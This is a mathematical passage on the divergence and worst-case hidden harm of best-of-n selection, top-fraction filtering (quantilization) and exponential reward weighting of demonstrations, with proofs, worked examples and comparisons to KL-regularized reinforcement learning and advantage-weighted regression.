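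The estimator is hard to apply directly to demonstrations because nobody knows the probability of a particular human trajectory. But exact repeats are rare in recorded human movement, and attempts with tied scores are easy to count. If a judge gives each attempt one to five stars and a fifth of attempts get five, then ε = 0.2 and the divergence of best-of-10 is at most 1.27 nats, compared with 1.40 from the formula.

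### Mroueh's proof and other divergences

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same upper bound with a method that allows ties and also works for other divergences. The proof replaces each attempt's rank u with t = −ln(1 − u). If u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then t follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The conversion preserves order, so the best of n attempts has the largest of n independent exponential values. The KL divergence of the largest value's distribution from that of a single value is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n.

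By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between their distributions, even if the function is partly random. The score is a function of t, and the trajectory can be recovered from the score, with a random choice among trajectories that tie. Neither conversion can increase the divergence, so the exponential result is an upper bound. The bound is exact if neither conversion loses any divergence, which requires infinitely many outcomes, a different score for each, and a continuous, strictly increasing score distribution.

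The inequality holds for a whole class of divergences, so Mroueh only had to calculate each divergence for the exponential case. The table gives his bounds and their values at n = 10.

| Divergence | Upper bound for best-of-n | At n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 1.403 |
| KL(P‖Q) | n − 1 − ln n | 6.697 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 4.263 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.697 |
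| Squared Hellinger | 2(1 − √n)²/(n + 1) | 0.850 |
| Rényi, order α | 1/(α − 1) · ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)] | 1.661 at α = 2 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. For best-of-10, the event whose probability changes most is landing in the top 22.6%, which selection raises from 22.6% to 92.3%. KL(P||Q) is infinite for a top-fraction filter but finite here, because even a slow attempt has some chance of being the fastest of ten.

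These bounds can be as loose as the KL formula when scores tie. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the exact chi-squared divergence for a pass/fail score. With n samples and a pass rate of p, it is

[(1 − p)/p] · [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]².

For the coin this levels off at 1, whereas Mroueh's bound keeps growing at roughly n/2.

### Same KL, different maximum ratio

As the order α increases, Mroueh's Rényi bound rises from the KL formula to ln n. The limit is ln n because best-of-n multiplies an attempt's probability density by at most n, a ratio approached at the very top of the ranking. The KL divergence is lower than ln n by (n − 1)/n, a gap of up to 1 nat, which corresponds to a factor of 2.72 in the density ratio.

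Best-of-10 and a filter that keeps the top 24.6% of attempts each move the data by 1.403 nats. The filter multiplies the frequency of every attempt it keeps by 4.07, but best-of-10 multiplies the frequency of the fastest attempts by nearly 10. If the harmful 0.1% of table-clearing attempts are the fastest, the harm rate rises to 0.41% with the filter and to 1.0% with best-of-10.

The order can reverse if the harmful attempts rank elsewhere. If they are all close to u = 0.8, best-of-10 makes them 1.34 times as common and the harm rate is 0.13%, compared with 0.41% under the filter. Best-of-10 has the higher density ratio only for the top 9.5% of attempts. Someone who doesn't know where the harmful attempts rank has to plan for the larger maximum ratio.

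Best-of-n looks better on the usual measure of benefit, win rate, which is the chance that a selected attempt scores higher than an ordinary one. Without ties, its win rate is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and n of them belong to the selected side. Best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show that a filter keeping the top fraction q wins with probability 1 − q/2, which is 87.7% at q = 24.6%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* finds that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence. A developer who chooses a rule by its win rate per nat will therefore pick best-of-n, and will also get a larger maximum density ratio.

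The comparison changes if attempts are the scarce resource. With ten attempts per survivor, a top-tenth filter wins 95% of the time, more often than best-of-10. Both have a maximum ratio of 10, but the filter has a higher KL divergence, at 2.303 nats.

### Optimization power and the harmonic numbers

Mroueh's exponential values also give the average optimization power of best-of-n, as Yudkowsky defines it. The share of attempts at least as good as an attempt with rank u is 1 − u, so that attempt's optimization power in nats is −ln(1 − u), which equals its exponential value t. The average optimization power of best-of-n is therefore the average of the largest of n exponential values.

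Imagine n alarm clocks that ring at independent exponential times with mean 1. The first rings after 1/n on average. The remaining clocks have no memory of the time already passed, so the next one rings 1/(n − 1) later on average, and so on until the last. The average time of the last ring is the harmonic number

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

In bits, the average power is 1.44 for an unfiltered attempt, 2.16 for best-of-2, 4.23 for best-of-10, 7.48 for best-of-100 and 10.80 for best-of-1,000.

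For a top-fraction filter, the gain in average power equals the KL divergence. For best-of-10, the gain is H_10 − 1 = 1.93 nats, which exceeds the divergence of 1.40 nats. The difference between gain and divergence approaches 0.577 nats as n grows. This extra gain comes from the extreme top of the ranking, where the density ratio of best-of-n is largest.

Harmonic numbers can also be used to estimate a pass/fail filter's KL divergence when the pass rate q is unknown. Suppose operators repeat each task until an attempt passes, and M is the number of tries. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of H_(M−1), with H_0 = 0, is exactly ln(1/q), which is the filter's KL divergence. A success on the first try counts as 0, on the second as 1 and on the third as 1.5, and the average of these values over all tasks estimates the divergence.

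### Keeping several, selecting in stages and choosing softly

A developer may keep the top k of n attempts at each task instead of only one. The kept fraction is k/n, and the formula for filters that involve chance gives

Q(x)/P(x) = (n/k) · Pr(fewer than k rivals beat x).

The density ratio is therefore at most n/k and the KL divergence at most ln(n/k). Keeping the top 10 of 100 has the same maximum ratio as best-of-10, but its KL divergence is about 2.0 nats instead of 1.4. Larger groups make the cutoff more predictable, so the rule behaves more like an exact top-tenth filter. For the top 1,000 of 10,000, the divergence is within 0.03 nats of ln 10.

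Selection can also happen during an attempt. In blockwise best-of-n, a language model generates n versions of the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the usual best-of-n formula. People could record demonstrations in the same way, by trying each stage of a task twice and continuing from the better try. With ten stages, and so only twenty tries at single stages, the divergence is at most 10 × 0.193 = 1.93 nats. But each stage can double the frequency of a choice, so the density ratio of a whole trajectory can reach 2^10 = 1,024, whose logarithm is 6.93 nats. The KL divergence is then 5 nats below the maximum log ratio, compared with less than 1 nat when selecting among whole attempts.

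Soft best-of-n replaces the strict choice with a lottery. It draws n attempts and selects one with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where a lower temperature β favours high scores more strongly. At very low temperatures it becomes ordinary best-of-n. For scores between 0 and R, a bound by Aminian and colleagues puts the KL divergence at no more than

ln[n/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R/β))].

With n = 10, R = 1 and β = 1, this is 0.84 nats, well below ln 10.

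This bound depends on the range of the scores but not on how common the high scores are. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, tested it on eight outcomes with four sets of scores. The bound was the same for all four, but the true divergence was fairly small when the high scores went to outcomes that were already common and much larger when they went to rare ones.

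Their alternative needs only the selection probabilities within each group of n attempts. The estimate is ln n minus the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over many groups. It is never below the divergence of soft best-of-n, and it is less than ln 2 above the value that this divergence approaches for very large n. The method adds little for ordinary best-of-n, because one attempt in each group gets all the probability, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is ln n.

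## Weighting demonstrations by exponentiated reward

A developer who doesn't want to discard any demonstrations can keep them all and give the better ones more weight. Exponential reward weighting gives each trajectory x the weight exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is its score and β is a positive number, the temperature. The filtered distribution is

Q(x) = P(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) under P. Suppose the score of a table-clearing attempt is minus its time in seconds, and β is 10 seconds. Every ten seconds saved then multiplies an attempt's weight by e, or 2.72. A very high temperature leaves the data almost unchanged, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on the top score.

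This rule uses the size of the gaps between scores, whereas top-fraction filters and best-of-n use only the ranking of the attempts. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the constant cancels in Z. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Best-of-n is a special case of this rule, because its weight, u^(n−1), equals exp((n − 1)·ln u). The score is then the logarithm of the rank, and the temperature β is 1/(n − 1).

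### From temperature to KL divergence

The logarithm of the density ratio is R(x)/β − ln Z, and its average under Q is

KL(Q||P) = E_Q[R]/β − ln Z.

This formula is easy to compute but hides what makes the divergence large or small. Write λ for 1/β and start from λ = 0, where Q equals P. As λ increases, ln Z grows at the rate E_Q[R], and E_Q[R] grows at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under Q. Differentiating the formula gives

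dKL/dλ = E_Q[R] + λ·Var_λ(R) − E_Q[R] = λ·Var_λ(R),

where Var_s(R) means the variance of the scores after weighting at inverse temperature s. Therefore

KL(Q||P) = ∫ s·Var_s(R) ds, from s = 0 to λ.

The divergence depends on the spread of the scores as well as the temperature. When the weighting is weak, their variance stays close to its original value σ², so the divergence is about λ²σ²/2. Strong weighting moves most of the weight to the highest scores, and the divergence then depends on how spread out those are.

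The spread of scores also limits how much the weighting can achieve. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, applied exponential weights to whole trajectories in simulated control tasks, where the learner learned only from a fixed record. Weighting helped a lot when a few trajectories scored far above the average, but no weighting helped when all the scores were close together.

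### Gaussian scores

If scores under P follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, weighting raises the mean by λσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The variance in the integral is constant, so the divergence is exactly

KL(Q||P) = λ²σ²/2.

Suppose clearing times average 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. At β = 10 seconds, the average falls to 50 seconds and the divergence is 0.5 nats. At β = 5 seconds, the average falls to 40 seconds and the divergence is 2 nats. With β held at 10 seconds, the divergence would be 0.02 nats if the standard deviation were 2 seconds and 4.5 nats if it were 30 seconds, although times that spread out could not really be Gaussian, since none can be negative.

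An attempt z standard deviations above the mean has a density ratio of exp(λσz − λ²σ²/2), which grows without limit as z increases. The best of 10,000 attempts is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 10 seconds, that attempt becomes about 29 times as common, and the KL divergence is half a nat. A top-fraction filter with the same divergence keeps 61% of the attempts and makes each of them 1.65 times as common.

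Divergence from the human data grows faster with repeated weighting than with repeated filtering. Suppose a developer weights the data, trains a policy that copies it perfectly, collects new attempts from that policy and weights them again at the same temperature. After k rounds the weights are exp(kλR), so the divergence from the human data is k² times that of one round. If one round moves the policy 0.5 nats from the human data, three rounds move it 4.5 nats, whereas the divergences of successive top-fraction filters add.

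### Scores with a limited range

Many scores have a fixed range, such as a rating from 0 to 1. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible score. The variance of such a score can't exceed Δ²/4, which it reaches when half the scores sit at each end. Putting this into the integral gives

KL(Q||P) ≤ λ²Δ²/8.

The density ratio is at most exp(λΔ), because Z is at least the weight of the lowest score. The KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the maximum ratio, so it is at most λΔ. This is the tighter limit when λΔ is above 8.

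The first bound is nearly exact when the weighting is weak and the scores are split evenly between the two ends of their range. At β = 2Δ, for example, the bound is 0.031 nats and the true divergence is 0.030. When the weighting is strong, both bounds can be far above the true values, which depend on how the scores are distributed. At β = 0.05 with scores between 0 and 1, the bounds are 20 nats and a ratio of 485 million.

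| Scores, weighted at β = 0.05 | KL in nats | Maximum density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half are 0 and half are 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2.00 | 20 |
| One in 1,000 is 1, the rest are 0 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

All three rows have the same range and temperature, but the divergence varies by a factor of ten.

### Pass/fail scores

Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the pass rate is p. Then Z = 1 − p + p·e^λ, and the share of passes in the weighted data is π = p·e^λ/Z. All passes have the density ratio π/p, all failures have the ratio (1 − π)/(1 − p), and

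KL(Q||P) = π·ln(π/p) + (1 − π)·ln[(1 − π)/(1 − p)].

| Temperature β, with p = 10% | Passes in the weighted data | KL in nats | Density ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.408 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.958 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.298 | 10.0 |

As the temperature β falls, failures lose nearly all their weight and the rule approaches a filter that keeps only passes. The KL divergence levels off at ln(1/p), which is 2.303 nats here, and the maximum ratio levels off at 1/p.

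### Heavy-tailed scores

If the probability of a score above r falls more slowly than exponentially, as 1/r² does, then Z, the average of exp(R/β), is infinite at every temperature and Q doesn't exist. Profits from trading might have such a distribution. If the tail is exponential, Q exists only when the temperature is high enough. For scores that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the divergence is 0.31 nats at β = 2 and 6.8 nats at β = 1.11, and Q doesn't exist at β = 1 or below.

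A finite dataset always has a finite Z, so the software runs without an error. Suppose the probability of a score above r is 1/r² for r of at least 1. Half of all scores are then below 1.41, and the two highest in a sample of 10,000 are typically around 100 and 71. A temperature of β = 5 multiplies the weight of a median attempt by only 1.33, but it gives the top attempt about 350 times the weight of the runner-up and 99.7% of the total. The divergence is about 9.2 nats, almost the same as keeping only one attempt out of 10,000 (9.21 nats). A policy trained on these weights mostly copies one demonstration, which may have scored so high through luck or a recording error.

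### The highest score for a given KL

Exponential weighting gives the highest expected score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from P. To prove this, take any rival distribution Q′ and expand its divergence from Q:

KL(Q′||Q) = KL(Q′||P) − λ·E_Q′[R] + ln Z.

Rearranging gives λ·E_Q′[R] = KL(Q′||P) + ln Z − KL(Q′||Q). KL(Q′||Q) is never negative, so if Q′ is no further from P than Q is, its expected score is at most [KL(Q||P) + ln Z]/λ, which is the expected score under Q, with equality only if Q′ = Q.

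The table compares three rules on Gaussian scores, each with a divergence of 1.403 nats. For the last column, we assume that the harmful attempts are the fastest 0.1%.

| Rule | Gain in mean score, in standard deviations | Maximum density ratio | Harm rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.60σ | 1.67 | no limit | 7.8% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Keep the top 24.6% | 1.28 | 4.07 | 0.41% |

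Exponential weighting raises the average score 9% more than best-of-10 does, but in this worst case it causes nearly eight times as much harm. It gets the extra score by giving the very fastest attempts much more weight. The top-fraction filter gives the highest expected score when the limit is on the density ratio instead of the KL divergence.

Mroueh shows that if the tails of the scores under P are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the mean score by more than σ·√(2·KL). Exponential weighting of Gaussian scores reaches this limit exactly, since it raises the mean by λσ² at a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. A better training algorithm can't raise the limit, but the limit can be higher if the base distribution has heavier upper tails. For one class of such distributions, Mroueh's limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

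### The link to KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The quantity to maximise is

E_π[R] − β·KL(π||P),

where π is the new policy and P is the original one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is P(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z, the distribution that exponential weighting produces. The expansion above gives the reason, because the objective equals β·ln Z − β·KL(π||Q) and is highest when π = Q. The penalty coefficient and the temperature are the same number. So a developer who clones exponentially weighted demonstrations is aiming at the same target as one who runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty against the human distribution.

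Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief, exp(R/β) as the evidence and Q as the updated belief. They describe pass/fail selection as the case where the evidence is 0 or 1. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can give zero weight to every answer that contains a curse and keep the rest in their original proportions.

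They also explain that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This happens even if the reward perfectly captures what people want, because a diverse set of slightly worse answers always has a lower average reward. Lowering β towards zero likewise concentrates the weight in a list of demonstrations on the highest-scoring one.

Both methods target Q, but reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises KL(π||Q), while cloning the weighted data minimises KL(Q||π). They give the same policy only if the model can match Q. Reinforcement learning also draws fresh samples as it trains, so it can find high-scoring behaviour that is possible under P but missing from a finite set of recordings.

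### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Robotics researchers used exponential weights well before language models made KL penalties common. Reward-weighted regression, which dates from 2007, alternates between collecting attempts with the current policy and training a new policy to imitate them. It weights each action by exp(R/β), where R is the total reward that followed. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, changed the weight to

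exp[(R − V(s))/β],

where V(s) is the average reward that follows from situation s. The difference R − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than usual from that point. They derived the weight by maximising the expected improvement over the earlier policy subject to a limit on the average KL divergence per action.

Subtracting V(s) changes how much each situation counts in training, but not the target policy within a situation, because the factor it introduces also appears in the normalising constant and cancels. Suppose people usually clear an easy table in 30 seconds and a hard one in 90. At β = 10 seconds, a typical attempt at the easy table has e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of a typical attempt at the hard one. Weighting by advantage gives the two attempts equal weight. This probably explains much of the benefit that Peng and colleagues found, since performance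 dropped noticeably when they removed the baseline V(s). In a benchmark where a simulated two-legged cheetah learns to run, advantage-weighted regression had an average return of 9,136, compared with 1,400 for reward-weighted regression, though the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the reuse of old data.

Peng and colleagues also trained policies on fixed recordings, without collecting new attempts. In this setting, their method becomes a weighted form of behaviour cloning. The resulting policies performed about as well as the agents that made the recordings, or better.

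The divergence per trajectory can be large even when the divergence per action is limited. Suppose the advantages of human actions are Gaussian with standard deviation β in every situation. The target policy then diverges by 0.5 nats per action, or 50 nats over an attempt of 100 actions.

Exponential weights also favour lucky attempts. Hong and colleagues warn that weighting by total reward favours trajectories with a lucky start, so they subtract the expected reward for each starting situation. That correction can't remove luck during the attempt. Suppose a careful way of moving a cup always takes 50 seconds, while throwing it takes 40 or 60 seconds with equal probability, so the average time is the same. At β = 10, the weights of the throws average (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54 times the weight of the careful attempts, because the exponential raises the weight of a fast throw more than it lowers the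 weight of a slow one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that replacing an average reward with a single outcome inside the exponential introduces this kind of bias, though they found the method effective anyway.

### Normalising the scores

A temperature that suits scores in seconds will not suit scores in minutes or points. Hong and colleagues therefore rescale the scores in each dataset so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This keeps the divergence at or below 1/(8β²) nats, by the bound for a limited range, but it makes the result sensitive to a single extreme score. Suppose 10,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a recording error adds one score of 10. Rescaling compresses the other scores into the range from 0 to 0.1. At β = 0.05, the demonstration with the wrong score then gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

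*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) instead shifts and scales the exponents to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a step it credits to Peng and colleagues. If the exponents are Gaussian, the divergence is 0.5 nats in every dataset. For other distributions, it still depends on the tails. The original temperature cancels out, so changing the divergence requires multiplying the standardised exponents by a constant.

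### Clipping the weights

Very large weights can make training unstable, so Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20. They use β = 0.05 in all their experiments. The table uses the same cap for Gaussian scores standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Temperature β | KL without a cap, in nats | KL with a cap of 20, in nats | Maximum density ratio with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
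| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 12.2 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.73 | 2.2 |

At β = 0.05, the 44% of attempts that score more than 0.15 standard deviations above the mean all receive the maximum weight, and most of the rest have almost none. The rule is then roughly a filter that keeps the better half of the attempts. It becomes exactly this filter as β approaches zero, with a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore brings the data slightly closer to the original.

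If a cap determines most of the weights, changing the temperature has little effect on them. This may help to explain why varying the temperature of advantage-weighted regression had little or no effect on performance in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The density ratio is the weight divided by the average weight, so it can exceed a cap on the weights when the average is below 1. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 passes, and the developer standardises the scores and uses β = 0.05 with a cap of 20. Passes get a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 0.53, so the average weight is 0.55 and the density ratio of a pass is 36. To limit the ratio, the developer has to adjust the cap until the cap divided by the average weight equals the desired limit.

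With that adjustment, clipped exponential weights give the highest expected score for any combination of KL divergence and maximum density ratio that they can produce. The proof adds the limit on the ratio to the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The solution is proportional to P·exp(R/β) where the ratio is below the limit, and the ratio equals the limit everywhere else.

The choice of cap matters a great deal, because clipping treats all demonstrations above it as equally good. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) makes a similar criticism of hard clipping in a related problem, estimating how well one policy would do from records of another, where it is sensitive to the threshold and can make different policies look equally good.

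### Other weights

Exponential weights never reach zero, so even the worst demonstration keeps some influence. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the exponential with

[1 + (1 − κ)·A/β]^(1/(1−κ)),

where A is the advantage and κ is a number below 1. The weight is zero wherever the bracket is negative, so actions with an advantage below −β/(1 − κ) drop out completely. High scores also gain less. With κ = 0, an action whose advantage is 3β gets a weight of 4, compared with 20 under the exponential. In the heavy-tailed example with β = 5, the top attempt would be about 21 times as common as before, while the exponential makes it nearly 10,000 times as common.

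*SHIFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning video generators, starts by approximating the exponential with the same linear weight, 1 + A/β. It then drops the 1 and uses the advantage itself as the weight, with a separate loss for imitating real videos. Below-average samples get negative weights, which push the model away from them. Negative weights don't define a probability distribution, so this training signal has no density ratio or KL divergence from P.

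*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives several weighting rules from different ways of estimating a situation's value. One uses two weights, τ for actions that score above a threshold and 1 − τ for those below it. With τ = 0.9, the better actions get nine times the weight of the others, so the density ratio can't exceed 9, however extreme the scores are.

They also warn that weights may have little effect on a very flexible model, which can learn every training example regardless of its weight. They therefore train an unweighted model of the recorded behaviour. When the policy has to act, they sample several actions from this model and use the weights to choose among them, which is close to soft best-of-n.

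### Reading the divergence off the weights

A developer can calculate the divergence from the weights alone, whichever rule produced them. Let v_i be the weight of demonstration i after dividing by the total, so that the N weights add up to 1. If P gives each demonstration a probability of 1/N, its density ratio is N·v_i, and

KL(Q||P) = Σ v_i · ln(N·v_i) = ln N − H,

where H = −Σ v_i · ln v_i is the entropy of the weights. Equal weights have an entropy of ln N and a divergence of zero. Hong and colleagues add an entropy bonus to keep their weights from collapsing onto the best trajectory, and this formula shows that the bonus is a KL penalty by another name.

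Statisticians summarise uneven weights by an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, show that the common versions belong to one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies. If the N demonstrations are equally likely under P, the Rényi divergence of the weighted distribution from P is log(N/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size of the same order.

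For example, if five attempts lasted 40, 50, 60, 60 and 70 seconds and β = 10 seconds, their raw weights relative to a 60-second attempt are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37. These sum to 12.48, so the normalised weights are 0.592, 0.218, 0.080, 0.080 and 0.029.

| Order | Effective sample size | Value | Divergence, ln(5/value), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(H), the perplexity | 3.16 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 1/Σ v_i² | 2.43 | 0.723 |
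| Infinite | 1/max v_i | 1.69 | 1.086 |

The first row gives the KL divergence, and the last gives a maximum density ratio of 5/1.69 = 2.96. Software usually reports the order-2 version. Martino and Elvira interpret it as the average number of pairs that must be drawn at random, according to the weights, to get a pair in which both draws are the same demonstration. Here that number is 2.43. The infinite-order version is the average number of draws needed to get the top demonstration. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes it as more conservative than the order-2 version because it depends only on the largest weight. For a top-fraction filter, all three versions equal the number of demonstrations kept.

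The order-2 figure also limits the maximum density ratio, because the square of the largest weight can't exceed the sum of all the squared weights. The ratio is therefore at most N divided by the square root of the order-2 effective sample size, which is 3.21 in the example. Martino and Elvira print a stronger inequality, that the order-2 size is at most twice the infinite-order size, but this is a mistake. Their derivation gives the square of the infinite-order size, not its double. If one demonstration has a weight of 0.1 and a million others share the rest equally, the order-2 size is about 100 and the infinite-order size is 10.

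These formulas treat the recorded demonstrations as the whole of P. If the demonstrations are a sample from a wider population, the calculated divergence can be far too low, because it can never exceed ln N for N demonstrations. For example, standardised Gaussian scores weighted at β = 0.2 have a true divergence of 12.5 nats, but the value calculated from 10,000 demonstrations can't exceed 9.21 nats. An effective sample size close to 1 is a warning that the calculated divergence may be too low.

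A large effective sample size can also mislead, because the weights don't measure how similar the demonstrations are. Martino and Elvira point out that equal weights can occur even when all the samples are nearly identical or come from an unrepresentative region. For example, a thousand equally weighted recordings of one operator repeating the same motion have an effective sample size of 1,000.

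## The maximum density ratio as a limit on harm

A developer who knows the maximum density ratio can set an upper bound on the harm after filtering, as a multiple of the harm in the original demonstrations, without knowing what the harm is. Jessica Taylor proved this for quantilizers in a workshop paper for the AAAI-16 artificial intelligence conference. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives an example of the kind of case she had in mind. A program told to make money on the stock market may crash the market because its score doesn't account for crashes.

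### The bound and its proof

Let c(x) be the hidden cost of trajectory x, a non-negative harm that the score doesn't measure, and let M be the maximum density ratio. The average cost after filtering is

E_Q[c] = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · c(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x) · c(x) = M · E_P[c].

The inequality replaces every density ratio with the largest one. This cannot lower the sum, because c is never negative. The proof does not use the score, so the bound holds however badly the score is chosen.

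The maximum density ratio M is 1/q for a filter that keeps the top fraction q, and at most n for best-of-n. Keeping the top 10% therefore multiplies the average hidden harm by at most 10, and keeping the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100.

In the table-clearing data, let c be 1 if the arm hits someone and 0 otherwise. The average of c is then the harm rate. By the bound, the filter that keeps the fastest tenth can raise this rate from 0.1% to at most 1%, which is the worst case seen earlier. If the harmful attempts are the fastest, best-of-10 selects one whenever at least one of the ten draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.999^10, or 0.996%, just below the bound of 1%.

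A filter that keeps the top fraction q of demonstrations reaches its worst case only if the demonstrations it keeps contain all the harm. It multiplies the average harm by the share of total harm in those demonstrations, divided by q. For example, keeping the fastest tenth triples the collision rate if that tenth contains 30% of the collisions, and halves the rate if it contains 5%.

The bound on a harm rate is useless when q is no larger than the rate before filtering. If 0.1% of attempts are harmful and the filter keeps only the top 0.1%, every attempt it keeps could be harmful.

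### Why no smaller factor works

Taylor also proved a converse. If only x*, the trajectory with the highest density ratio, is harmful, and its cost is 1/P(x*), then the average cost is 1 under P and Q(x*)/P(x*) = M under Q. An adversary who chose the hidden cost after seeing the filter could always choose this one, so no factor below M bounds the increase in average cost for every possible cost.

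For example, the exponential weighting moved the Gaussian clearing times by only half a nat, but it would make a harm that occurs only in the fastest of 10,000 attempts about 29 times as common.

If Q gives some probability to a trajectory that never occurs under P, no multiple of the average harm under P is sure to limit the average harm under Q. All the harm could be in that trajectory, so the average could be zero under P and anything under Q. Filters never add trajectories, but other ways of combining imitation with optimization can. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that in a continuous range of actions, each single action has zero probability under P. A policy that always takes one action therefore has no limit on its hidden harm, even if it chooses the action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour.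 If that action is harmful, the policy does harm every time, however human the action looks.

### Why the top-fraction filter scores highest

By Taylor's optimality theorem, the top-q filter has the highest expected score among all distributions whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q.

For the proof, let r be the score at the cutoff and let Q′ be any rival that respects the limit. Above the cutoff, the filter gives each trajectory the most probability allowed, so Q(x) is at least Q′(x). Below the cutoff, Q(x) is zero, so it is at most Q′(x). In both cases

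[Q(x) − Q′(x)] · [R(x) − r] ≥ 0.

When we sum this over all trajectories, the terms with r cancel because Q and Q′ both have a total probability of 1, which leaves E_Q[R] ≥ E_Q′[R]. Trajectories exactly at the cutoff contribute nothing, so it doesn't matter how the filter breaks ties.

Suppose the score and the hidden cost are in the same units, and the average hidden cost under P is at most k. The filter's average score minus hidden cost is then at least E_Q[R] − k/q. No other distribution has a better guarantee than a top-fraction filter with the right q. If another distribution has a maximum density ratio of M, its average hidden cost can be as high as M·k. The filter that keeps the top 1/M has an average hidden cost of at most M·k, and its average score is at least as high.

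The right q depends on how bad the harm is. This example assumes Gaussian clearing times with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and collisions in 0.1% of attempts. The last two columns show the guaranteed saving per attempt for a developer who would accept 1,000 or 10,000 seconds of extra work to prevent one collision.

| Kept fraction | Average time saved, in seconds | Guarantee at 1,000 seconds per collision | Guarantee at 10,000 seconds per collision |
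|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 2.2 | −9.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 6.0 | −12.0 |
| 18% | 14.6 | 9.0 | −41.0 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 7.5 | −82.5 |
| 1% | 26.7 | −73.3 | −973.3 |

The best guarantee comes from keeping about 18% of attempts at the lower penalty and about 82% at the higher one, where it is barely better than with no filter.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) works out a similar trade-off for an agent whose reward readings are false in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with high readings and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √0.001)², or about 0.06. For example, suppose rewards are spread evenly over the scale and the agent chooses from the top 3.2% of states. At most 0.1/3.2 of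 those, or about 3.2%, can be corrupt. The rest give at least 0.968, so the average is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. An agent that went straight to the highest reading might end up in a corrupt state and get nothing.

These theorems cover the worst case for where the harm is. A developer who suspects that the harm is at the very top of the ranking could keep the attempts between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead. The maximum ratio is still 10, so the guarantee is no better, and the average saving drops from 17.5 to 13.0 seconds. But if the collisions are the fastest 0.1% of attempts, this filter removes all of them.

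### When the hidden part can also be good

Taylor's bound applies only when costs are never negative. But people also do useful things that no score records, and a filter can remove those. Carey studies this case as a "robust reward problem", in which true performance is the score R plus a hidden reward I that may be positive or negative. The only assumption about the demonstrations is that I averages at least −k under P. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the score but should then get it roughly right in the demonstrations. Carey asks which strategy guarantees the highest true performance across all hidden rewards that meet this condition. The answer depends on the upper and lower limits of I.

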